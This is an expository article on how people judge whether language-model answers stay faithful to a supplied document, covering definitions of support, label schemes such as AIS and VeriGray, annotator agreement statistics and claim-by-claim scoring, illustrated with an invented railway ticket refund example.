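# Human evaluation of whether model answers stay faithful to supplied content

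## What evaluators are asked to judge

People often give a language model a document with a question or instruction and expect an answer that stays within the document. A tenant might paste in a lease and ask when it ends, or a nurse might ask for a one-paragraph summary of a patient's notes. In human evaluation of faithfulness, people check such answers against the document and judge whether it supports what the model wrote. Researchers use these judgements to compare models, to train them, and to check the automated systems that now do much of the judging.

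The *source* is the document, or the set of passages or records, that the model receives. The common cases are summarization, question answering over a document, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system picks passages from a large collection and the model writes its answer from them. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,719 prompts that illustrates the setting. Human writers paired each document, up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) long, with a request and an instruction to use only the document. In one prompt, the document compares economic systems, the user asks which famous economists it mentions, and the instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. An evaluator must decide how to judge an answer that names the right economists but does so in one plain sentence.

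### A ticket refund

A small invented case has most of the difficulties in it. A railway company posts this notice:

> Tickets may be refunded up to 48 hours before departure. A fee of 15 euros is deducted. Refunds are paid to the original card. Promotional tickets cannot be refunded.

The model's task is to say, using only the notice and in at most two sentences, whether a customer with a standard ticket for a train in three days can get her money back. Answer A reads:

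> Yes, you can get a refund because your train leaves in more than 48 hours. A 15 euro fee applies, and the money will reach your card within five working days.

Answer B reads:

> Yes, a standard ticket can be refunded until 48 hours before departure. The refund goes to the original card.

Answer A is warmer and fuller, and it includes the fee, which the customer would surely want to know. But it is three sentences long, one over the limit, and it gives a delivery time of five working days, which may well be right but isn't in the notice. Answer B keeps to two sentences and gives no delivery time, but it omits the fee, so a customer will probably expect the whole fare back. Which answer is better depends on what the researchers told the evaluator to judge, and sometimes on criteria they forgot to specify.

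### Four properties that come apart

An answer has *faithfulness*, or grounding, if the source supports every claim in it, a claim being the smallest statement that someone can check by itself. *Factuality* is truth about the world, whatever the source contains. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a news story that mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. That is true, and a golf fan would see the support at once, but the link between the jacket and the tournament comes from outside the story. Ding and colleagues label such sentences separately and reserve "fabricated" for claims that neither the document nor outside knowledge supports. In their collection of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9 percent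 on average across models needed outside knowledge. About 6 percent of the sentences by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were hallucinated, the field's usual term for made up or wrong.

An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. If the railway had raised its fee to 20 euros but left up the old notice, an answer that gave the fee as 15 euros would be both. It is harder to decide how much background knowledge a reader may use when interpreting the source. Formal definitions of support are meant to settle this, such as the one Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*.

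*Instruction adherence* is whether the answer does what the user asked, including keeping to any limits on length, format and scope. The one-sentence answer about the economists is faithful and true but doesn't follow the instructions. An answer that adds a correct fact from the model's memory also fails if the user wanted only the document used. Adherence and faithfulness overlap in this second case, because the unsupported claim also breaches the instruction. An evaluator who scores the two separately could mark answer A down twice for its claim about five working days.

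*Completeness* is whether the answer contains what the person needed from the source. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, answered with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer stays within the document but is useless. They disqualify such answers and count them as inaccurate, because a model could otherwise score well by claiming very little. Their check is a single yes or no on whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request, so it combines completeness and adherence. The ticket example shows why someone might want to judge the two separately. Answer B breaks no explicit instruction but leaves out the fee. The customer did not ask about fees, though, and "can I get my money back" arguably has a complete answer without mentioning one.

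An answer can also be complete but wrong. For questions about images, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had people list the essential facts for each image, then scored separately whether an answer covered them and whether it contradicted anything. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but put the artist's signature in white in a corner of the mural, when the name is in black below it. The two scores ranked models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7 percent of its answers, compared with 59.9 percent for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 64.7 percent of answers compared with 58.8 percent. On the combined measure, which requires both, the two models were less than three points apart.

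Besides these four, evaluators see an answer's *presentation*, whether or not they are asked to look at it. Presentation is everything about an answer other than what it claims, including its tone, confidence, layout and wording. In answer A, it includes the bold type and the word "absolutely".

### Comparing two answers, checking one

Evaluators work in two basic ways. In one, *pairwise judgement*, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie or rating the strength of their preference. The result depends on what the person takes "better" to mean. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hid which system had written each answer, shuffled the labels A and B for every question, and told annotators to judge content rather than presentation. Hiding the systems' identities and shuffling the labels control for reputation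 and position, but the instruction alone cannot guarantee that annotators ignored presentation.

The guidelines in *PADMÉ* (2026), which concern conversations with AI agents, are much narrower. Annotators judge each pair on one named criterion and disregard the rest, so a conversation can fail at its task and still win. If they cannot decide which conversation is better, they must still pick one and rate their confidence at zero. Of the ticket answers, B would win on length alone and A on warmth alone. If no criterion is named, the evaluator has to weigh a missing fee against an unexplained delivery time, and only the final choice of A or B is recorded.

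Researchers can build the preference from smaller judgements. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), people labelled whether each answer met each constraint in the request, and the researchers derived preferences from those labels. Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, including pairs in which the answers differed a lot in style or the answer that followed the request less closely was better written. This filtering gives a clean test of adherence, but it also removes pairs much like the two ticket answers, which a real evaluator would struggle to judge.

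In *case-level review*, an evaluator checks one answer closely against its source and records a verdict and evidence for each claim. Ding and colleagues used a procedure close to this, but checked sentences rather than claims. When the document did not support a sentence, their annotators searched the web and saved the page that did. When they judged a sentence unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. Finding the relevant passage took the most time, so the team built a tool that highlights likely ones. This kind of review shows where an answer goes wrong, but it does not by itself determine which of two flawed answers would serve the customer better.

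Evaluators differ in training and expertise. Crowd workers take small paid tasks through online platforms. Trained annotators study guidelines first, and the two graduate students who labelled sentences for Ding and colleagues had to pass a quiz on hard cases. Specialists such as doctors or lawyers can catch errors that others would miss. Ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, usually without guidelines and often without a source to check against. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used fixed steps for comparing long research reports, because annotators tend to make up their minds after skimming a few paragraphs. Its 16 annotators wrote down what the query needed, read each report in full, and only then compared the reports.

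*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed how researchers run such evaluations. The team screened 12,418 papers from the main language-processing venues of 2019 to 2024 and found 61 in which people looked for hallucinations, containing 64 evaluations. Summarization was the task in 31 of them. Most evaluators checked answers against the source; only seven papers used outside knowledge as the standard, and in 11 the survey team could not tell what the standard was. Evaluators assigned category labels, such as hallucinated or not, in 28 evaluations, used rating scales in 14, marked stretches of text in 12 and compared pairs of answers in only five. The annotators were students in 15 evaluations, crowd workers in 14 and experts in 12, and in at least ten the researchers did not identify them.

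The definitions varied as much as the methods. They differed in what annotators checked the text against, how many kinds of error they distinguished, and whether a claim had to contradict the source to count as an error or merely lack support in it. The notice neither states nor contradicts the five working days, so that claim is an error only if lack of support is enough. Some definitions were hardly usable. One assigned a score of 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and researchers showed their annotators examples in only six cases. The team read the 150 papers in which the search terms occurred most often, not a random sample, so the survey includes few papers that mention human evaluation only in passing, and the reporting in those may well be worse.

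### Measuring agreement

If two people check the same answers and reach the same verdicts, that is some reason to trust the verdicts. The percentage of matching labels is a poor guide, though, because two annotators who approve nearly everything will match most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal; the arithmetic is the same for faithful and unfaithful answers. They agree on 11 normal traces and 6 abnormal ones, so $p_o = 17/20 = 0.85$. One labels 30 percent of the traces abnormal and the other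 45 percent. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both choose "abnormal" with probability $0.30 \times 0.45 = 0.135$ and both choose "normal" with probability $0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.385$, so $p_e = 0.52$. Kappa is then $(0.85 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.69$, which means their agreement is about 69 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement. If the annotators disagree by an amount $D_o$, and would have disagreed by $D_e$ had they labelled at random, then $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha handles any number of annotators and missing labels, and that on a rating scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, with a correction for small samples, so it may not exactly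 equal kappa. For the obstetricians, both are 0.69.

When nearly every answer is faithful, both measures can be close to zero even if annotators almost always agree. If one annotator approves all 200 answers in a set and another approves 199, they match 99.5 percent of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 99.5 percent, so kappa is zero. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar result for a question-answering system for the Danish national encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.78, and alpha was 0.01. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to the crowding of scores at the top rather than to genuine disagreement. That seems a little generous, because alpha would have been high if the annotators had marked down the same few answers by the same amount, however few those answers were. The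 averaged scores were not pure noise, since they correlated with those of an automated judge (a rank correlation of 0.59). The low alpha hardly matters to someone checking whether the system is usually faithful, but it matters a lot to someone looking for the rare bad answer.

Some researchers report the correlation between annotators' scores, which differs from agreement because it is unaffected by a constant gap between the scores. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two domain experts scored 50 answers between 0 and 1, and their scores correlated at 0.96 even though one expert averaged 0.75 and the other 0.70. Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the annotators have to draw. In *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test set for RAG, agreement was high for broad faithfulness labels and low for detailed ones, even after much work on the guidelines.

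There is no accepted threshold for good agreement, and James notes that the usual labels for ranges of kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are still disputed. Of the 64 evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 27 had no agreement score, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and two low, which suggests that some researchers do not report low scores. Two annotators can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they both skip the last page of a document.

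### What the labels are for

Human labels are used to rank models on leaderboards, to choose between old and new versions of a model, and to train systems. For example, one system learned criteria for grading research reports from the 16 annotators' choices between reports. If evaluators consistently preferred answers like A, a model trained on their choices could learn to supply delivery times.

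A third use of human verdicts, which has grown quickly, is to test automated judges. An *automated judge* is a language model that gives verdicts in place of a human evaluator, at far lower cost. Schmidtová and colleagues found such judges in one paper on hallucination from 2023 and in 40 from 2024, while the share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation fell. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on each of three judge models and compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers, most of them faithful. With one template, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human labels 84 percent of the time, but it passed 98 percent of the answers that humans had labeled unfaithful. Such errors are called *false approvals*. With the template that the researchers chose for it, GPT-4o matched the labels 81 percent of the time and passed 32 percent of the unfaithful answers.

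## Definitions of support and the cases they leave unclear

Counting a judge's false approvals requires a definition of support. In the ticket case, the five working days are plainly unsupported. The claim that a *standard* ticket can be refunded is less clear, because the word "standard" isn't in the notice and the reader has to assume that a standard ticket is not a promotional one.

### The "according to" test

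Rashkin and colleagues call their definition of support Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It applies to sentences that a reader can interpret knowing only when they were written, such as "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" but not "He was 25". A sentence $s$ is attributable to a passage $P$ if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$". If the passage gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the hearer can subtract the dates and agree. The time of writing matters because a passage that dates Harrison's death to 2001 supports "Harrison died over 15 years ago" today but would not have supported it in 2010.

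Most sentences in an answer depend on what came before them, so the test applies to a paraphrase that has the same meaning without the context. Linguists call this an *explicature*. If a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the model replies "25 years old", the explicature is the full sentence about Harrison and the album. A sentence then has to meet four conditions:

1. The system supplies a passage $P$ along with the sentence.
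2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. Its explicature is a declarative sentence that stands alone.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$", followed by the explicature.

The reply "the band was The Beatles" would fail in that conversation, because it is unclear which band the model means. The passage does not have to be true, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

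Annotators work in two stages. They first see the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they can interpret all of it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, since annotators who can see it may use it to fill the gaps in a vague answer. If the answer passes, they see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the answer, so an answer fails if even one detail is unsupported. They can also set an item aside, for instance if only an expert could understand the source.

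Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad applied these labels to four datasets, with five judging each answer. The datasets covered conversational question answering (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and descriptions of tables (ToTTo). The scores varied as they should if the labels are meaningful. On QReCC, about 88 percent of the interpretable answers were attributable when a fine-tuned model had seen the passage, compared with 22 to 25 percent when it had not. News summaries copied from the article by a system scored 99 percent, and those a model wrote in its own words scored 87 percent. The dataset's own summaries, which journalists had written as article highlights, scored only 54 percent.

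Annotators agreed fairly well on attribution, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 (news summaries) and 0.79 (Wizard of Wikipedia). On interpretability, alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.91. Two of the researchers, who had helped write the definition, also labelled 50 items from each of two datasets. The annotators' alpha against these expert labels was 0.61 for attribution on the news summaries and 0.54 on QReCC. For the interpretability of the summaries it was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts were usually stricter. In one case, the answer named a charity that John Mayer had founded, but the passage's sentence about its founding gave only "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer but the experts did not, apparently because the surname alone left some doubt about who was meant, although the next sentence gave the full name. The annotators may have agreed more with each other than with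 the experts partly because they had trained together.

### Readers who know different things

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that no real annotator is a generic hearer. They give the example of a passage with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Most people know that, but fewer know that a green jacket means a win at the Masters, which the claim about Jack Nicklaus's six titles depends on. Two annotators could therefore disagree about that claim while both applying the test correctly. A golf fan would affirm "According to the story, Nicklaus won the Masters six times" without noticing that they had added anything, while someone who had never watched golf would refuse.

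Guidelines could settle this by stating how much a reader may infer, but researchers word them differently. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts an automated judge to require that the document directly support or "trivially" entail every claim, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) requires only that the document "strongly" imply the statement. The refund for a standard ticket would easily pass the second rule, but a cautious judge might well reject it under the first. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people may rely on AI systems, leaves each application to define the relation "this source supports this claim at this time", so it doesn't help annotators decide such cases.

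### A decision tree with a place for outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues give the golf case its own label. Their test set, VeriGray, uses the document $D$ and external world knowledge $E$. They write $D \vDash s$ when the document entails the sentence $s$, meaning that $s$ must be true if everything in $D$ is true.

An annotator first decides whether the sentence states a fact. An offer to tell the reader more, for example, does not, so it is labeled *No-Fact*. If the sentence does state a fact, the annotator decides whether the document entails it. An entailed sentence is *Explicitly-Supported* if everything in it has a counterpart in the document and *Implicitly-Supported* if the reader has to draw a conclusion. If the document does not entail the sentence, the annotator checks whether the document contradicts it and, if not, whether the document and outside knowledge together entail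 it. A sentence that gets different labels on different readings is *Ambiguous*.

| Label | Condition | Example from VeriGray |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, and each event, relation or state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | A summary gives the date on which a Su-24 jet was shot down and the day its black box was opened, both of which are in the story |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, but $s$ is not Explicitly-Supported | The story mentions championships in 2021 and 2007 that had no bidding process; the summary adds that 2021 was "not the first time" |
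| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | A summary has Conor McGregor defending a title for the eighth time; in the story, the champion is Jose Aldo |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $(E \cup D) \nvDash s$ | A summary has the golfer Camilo Villegas tying a record with two holes-in-one; in the story, the record is the day's total of five |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $(E \cup D) \vDash s$ | Nicklaus's six Masters wins, from a story that mentions only green jackets |
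| Ambiguous | Different readings of $s$ or $D$ lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007"; the story dates the protests but not the move |

$E$ excludes knowledge of language, which Ding and colleagues treat as part of every document. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as knowledge of language. "Green jacket" could be treated as a fact about a tournament or as a phrase that golfers use for winning it. If it is treated as a phrase, the sentence about Nicklaus would be Implicitly-Supported.

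The definitions also assume that $D$ and $E$ never conflict. Suppose the railway has raised its fee to 20 euros but the notice still lists 15. In logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so $E \cup D$ would entail the claim about five working days. No annotator would reason like that, but the formal definitions give them no other way to handle the conflict.

In practice, outside knowledge meant whatever the annotators could find with a web search and support with a reliable page. If the railway promised refunds within five working days on its website, answer A's claim about delivery time would be Out-Dependent. The same claim would be Fabricated, even though it was true, if only the railway's staff knew it.

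Some cases needed their own rules. A summary may state a named source's claim as fact, but it must keep the uncertainty if the source is anonymous. Under the prompt for automated detectors, a sentence may make a weaker claim than the document but not a stronger one, so "Refunds usually arrive on the original card" would be acceptable, if odd, for a notice that doesn't include "usually".

The 2,044 sentences come from 412 summaries, and a second annotator reviewed each label. Five language models then judged the same sentences, and the annotators rechecked the label wherever a model's judgment differed. Sentences labelled Ambiguous or Out-Dependent, the most novel labels, skipped this last check.

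About 61 percent of sentences were Explicitly-Supported, 13 percent Implicitly-Supported, 12 percent Fabricated and 9 percent Out-Dependent, meaning they needed outside knowledge. Fewer than 1 percent were Ambiguous. The share that was Fabricated or Contradicting ranged from 3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's share was 6 percent, but another 16 percent of its sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, one of the two highest shares among the models. Counting those as errors too would raise its error rate to about 22 percent. Language models used as detectors mostly classified Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

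### Benign and questionable additions

VeriGray took its documents from an earlier test set, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which handles doubtful cases differently. *FaithBench* contains 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 passages, and favours passages on which automated detectors disagreed about many of the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the suspect stretches of text. They called a stretch *unwanted* if the passage contradicted it, or if it was neither supported by the passage nor true. They called it *benign* if it was clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic backed it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. They used *questionable* for cases that different people might label differently.

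The ranking of models depends on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 48 percent of its summaries, which tied it for third place out of ten. When questionable and benign content were included, its rate was 83 percent and it fell to seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40 to 67 percent, and it fell from first to second. These rates are high because the cases are hard, so they are a poor guide to ordinary summaries.

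Alpha was 0.749 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third category and benign counted as consistent. These figures are from after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as zero. In a pilot run, many passages required knowledge of European sports that the annotators lacked, so the team removed such samples, although the golf story apparently remained.

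Ding and colleagues object that the benign and questionable labels are too vague to apply consistently, and they relabel four sentences as evidence. In one, the story mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary dated the shortlist to 2014. All the original annotators had labeled this consistent, although the year has to come from outside the story, so Ding and colleagues seem right to object. Their case is weaker for a story in which Turkey insisted that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changed to "Syrian airspace". The original annotators all called this unwanted, and Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country. But Turkey is unlikely to have complained that a jet had stayed in Syrian airspace. Four chosen examples also can't show how often the labels were wrong.

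"Benign" depends partly on a guess about what a reader would welcome, which is subjective but close to what a company deploying a summarizer wants to know. "Out-Dependent" depends only on where the support comes from, so it applies to a true but irrelevant addition as well as a helpful one. "Benign" also covers additions that logic supports, some of which would be Implicitly-Supported in VeriGray and so count as faithful.

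### Whether true additions are errors

These labels reflect a disagreement over whether an answer may add true information that is not in the supplied content. The strict view counts such additions as errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) includes an answer about sesame milk that told the reader to grind the seeds to a powder and mix them with liquid. The annotator conceded that this "might be correct", but the label is still hallucination because the passages do not give the method.

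Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take the lenient view and would reserve the word "hallucination" for claims that are false. Retrieved passages can be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, they argue, so for checking facts it is more important to find false claims than unsupported ones. They split the probability that a claim is true according to whether the passages support it:

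$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

When a claim is scored by its probability of being true, faithfulness counts only as evidence of truth. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being faithful, and is true with probability 0.9 if it is faithful and 0.8 if it isn't. Its score is $0.09 + 0.72 = 0.81$, which is high even though there is a 90 percent chance that the passages don't support it.

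Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards side by side. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ any claim in the answer, with 1 meaning that the answer is hallucinated:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \nvDash c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \vDash \neg c \ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg \text{true}(c))]$$

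Under the strict rule, an answer fails if it makes even one claim that the reference does not entail, while under the lenient rule it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. Both rules lead to the same verdict on a right answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a right answer with a false detail. They differ on a right answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, as answer A does if refunds really do take five working days.

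To test how much the choice of standard matters, Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then judged the answers under both standards. Of the roughly 500 answers that the first person had called correct, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 when prompted with the strict standard and 76 when prompted for factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and 54 respectively, so it seems to have applied the strict standard more loosely. When the researchers cut the added material out of a set of answers, the rate of wrong flags under the strict prompt fell from 53 to 23 percent.

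This is good evidence that a strict judge gives misleading results when the goal is factual correctness. It does not show that the lenient standard is better, because, as Valjakka and colleagues point out, the flags are "wrong" only by that standard. The references were also short answer keys, so almost any elaboration went beyond them, whereas a document of several pages would support far more. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and answers from retrieved passages.

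Strictness is easiest to justify when the source is itself the authority. A nurse who asks for a summary of a patient's notes needs to know what is in the notes. If the model adds that the patient has no allergies, that may be true, but the nurse can't distinguish it from a guess and may not think to check. The same applies to leases, contracts and any request that tells the model to use only the document, as the FACTS Grounding prompts do. Strict labels also take less work, since the annotator needs only the source.

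Lenient labels suit open questions, where the passages are there to help and the user mostly wants a correct answer. Fadeeva and colleagues studied such questions, including how solar power generates electricity. Their prompt told the models to take about half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, so it would make no sense to penalize claims from outside the passages. But truth is harder to label than support. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search for the first labels. Its "true" labels were right about 90 percent of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40 percent of the time, so people had to review all of those. The team then dropped the claims that nobody could verify. In answers about a patient's notes, such claims might be most of what a model adds.

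Researchers with enough resources can label support and truth separately, so they don't have to choose between them in advance. Across all the models in VeriGray, about 15 percent of sentences are errors by the lenient count, and about 24 percent are errors if Out-Dependent sentences are included. With a single label of "hallucinated", readers couldn't tell which count they were looking at.

### What an answer leaves out

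All of these definitions test the claims in an answer. In the strict rule above, $y_{\text{faith}}$ is 1 only if some claim lacks support, so an answer with no claims scores a perfect 0. Answer B never mentions the 15 euro fee, but each of its two sentences can still pass.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, by contrast defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to address some part of the request. In its example, a user asks when Joe Biden became president and whom he defeated, and the reply gives only the date. This definition catches the omission, but it uses "faithfulness" for what is really completeness or instruction adherence. It would also miss the fee, because the customer asked only whether she could get her money back.

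Rashkin and colleagues come closer to covering misleading answers in their instructions to annotators than in their formal definition. Under these instructions, an answer is not fully attributable if its wording is misleading or it lacks important context. Annotators also judge a summary as a whole, because sentences that are each supported can together give a false picture, for example if the events are in the wrong order. VeriGray's labels apply to one sentence at a time, so they would not show this.

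Even so, "important context" depends on who is asking. Suppose a customer asks about refunds and the model replies, "Tickets may be refunded up to 48 hours before departure." The sentence appears word for word in the notice, so it is about as faithful as a sentence can be. But it omits the fee for standard tickets, and it misleads anyone with a promotional ticket, which cannot be refunded at all. An annotator who doesn't know which ticket the customer holds cannot tell how serious the omission is.

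## Reviewing one answer claim by claim

An annotator who cannot tell how serious an omission is can still check everything in the answer. In case-level review, a reviewer first splits the answer into claims. For each claim, the reviewer restores any context lost in the split, looks for the best evidence in the source, labels the claim and records the passage that justifies the label. A second reviewer repeats the work, and the two settle their disagreements. Research teams carry out these steps differently, and some of the differences change the verdict.

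### Working through the ticket answers

For the two ticket answers, a careful reviewer might produce this record:

| Claim, with context restored | Best evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The customer can get a refund on her standard ticket | "Tickets may be refunded up to 48 hours before departure" | Supported |
| A2. Her train leaves in more than 48 hours | The request: her train is in three days | Supported |
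| A3. A 15 euro fee applies to the refund | "A fee of 15 euros is deducted" | Supported |
| A4. The refund goes to her card | "Refunds are paid to the original card" | Supported |
| A5. The refund arrives within five working days | None | Unsupported |
| B1. The customer can get a refund on her standard ticket | As for A1 | Supported |
| B2. A standard ticket is refundable until 48 hours before departure | As for A1; only promotional tickets are excluded | Supported |
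| B3. The refund goes to the original card | As for A4 | Supported |

There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, split long summaries at conjunctions and punctuation because they found that whole sentences held too much information. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a small language model to split answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers averaged about 11 claims each.

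Their model also replaced pronouns with names and put back missing times and causes, because a claim is often unclear on its own. This step can introduce errors, and Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, lists wrongly restored names, times and places among the ways that checking can fail. In the ticket case, answer A promises the money to "your card". A reviewer who rewrites this as "the card she paid with" makes the claim more precise than the answer, and easier to support.

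The evidence for A2 is in the request, not the notice. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests clinical claims against quotations from medical guidelines. Its automated judge may not use the question as evidence, but must not fault a claim for a condition that the question supplies. By that sensible rule, A2 passes because the request supplies the departure time.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) used the labels Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned and Supplementary in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Supplementary is for remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". If several labels seemed to fit equally well, annotators chose Contradicted first and preferred Not Mentioned to Supported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators could choose "Cannot tell from evidence" when the evidence was vague,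 cut off or conflicting, or covered only part of the claim. Guan did not offer that option and told annotators to answer "not supported" if the text in front of them was insufficient.

Niwa and colleagues had annotators record the web address and the passage they relied on. For a false claim, annotators also marked the smallest stretch of text that had to be corrected to make the whole claim true. A reviewer who did the same for answer A would mark only "within five working days". When the source contains nothing about a claim, there is no passage to record, so someone who reads the record later cannot tell whether the reviewer searched thoroughly or skipped the search. That is a good reason to have a second reviewer search independently.

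For a third of their data, Chen and colleagues began with two annotators per answer. If the two disagreed, they added two more, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, they added another two. For the rest of the data, they used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate, removed the weakest annotators, and took a majority vote of three. Niwa and colleagues collected three labels per claim, but they let a "supported" or "refuted" label override "not enough information", even when outnumbered two to one. They took a majority vote only if "supported" and "refuted" labels conflicted. These rules settled 98 percent of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed the rest.

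The override makes sense when the supporting passage is hard to find, because one reviewer may find it when the other two miss it. But it also lets one reviewer's mistake overrule two correct judgments. If a reviewer misread "48 hours" in the notice as the time a refund takes to arrive, A5 would count as supported.

### Turning labels into a score

Let $f_i$ be 1 if the source supports claim $i$ and 0 if it does not. With $n$ claims, the two usual scores are the fraction supported and the *all-or-nothing* score:

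$$F_{\text{fraction}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \qquad\qquad F_{\text{all}} = \min_i f_i$$

Answer A scores $4/5 = 0.8$ by the first and 0 by the second. Answer B scores 1 by both.

The fraction depends on how the reviewer splits the answer. If she left A's last sentence whole, the fee, the card and the delivery time would count as one unsupported claim, and the fraction would be $2/3$, or 0.67. The all-or-nothing score would still be 0, but it depends on the answer's length. If every claim had an independent 98 percent chance of being supported, an answer with five claims would pass 90 percent of the time and an answer with 50 claims only 36 percent.

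Chen and colleagues use the all-or-nothing rule, giving the whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In their example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg has the right dates and correctly calls the battle a turning point, but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The passage says the battle had the most casualties of the war but gives no figure, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* gives reason to doubt that people follow this rule when they rate a whole summary at once instead of labeling each sentence.

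Neither score reflects how much a claim matters. Niwa and colleagues labelled this separately. Only a quarter of their claims answered the question directly, and about two thirds gave related information. In answer A, only A1 answers the question. If it were wrong, the customer might lose her whole fare, but the fraction would drop by 0.2, the same as it does for the delivery time. Krishna and colleagues also weighted all clauses equally and acknowledge this as a limitation, noting that importance depends on the reader and is hard to define consistently across subjects.

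The fee missing from answer B affects neither score, so to catch it a reviewer has to work from the source to the answer. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) checks model-written conclusions about medical evidence in both directions. It looks for each fact from the model's conclusion in the abstract and plain-language summary of a systematic review. It also looks for each fact from the review authors' own conclusions in the model's version. If the facts this customer needs are the deadline, the fee and the card, answer B has two out of three. But somebody has to choose that list, and adding the rule about promotional tickets, which doesn't affect her, would make it two out of four.

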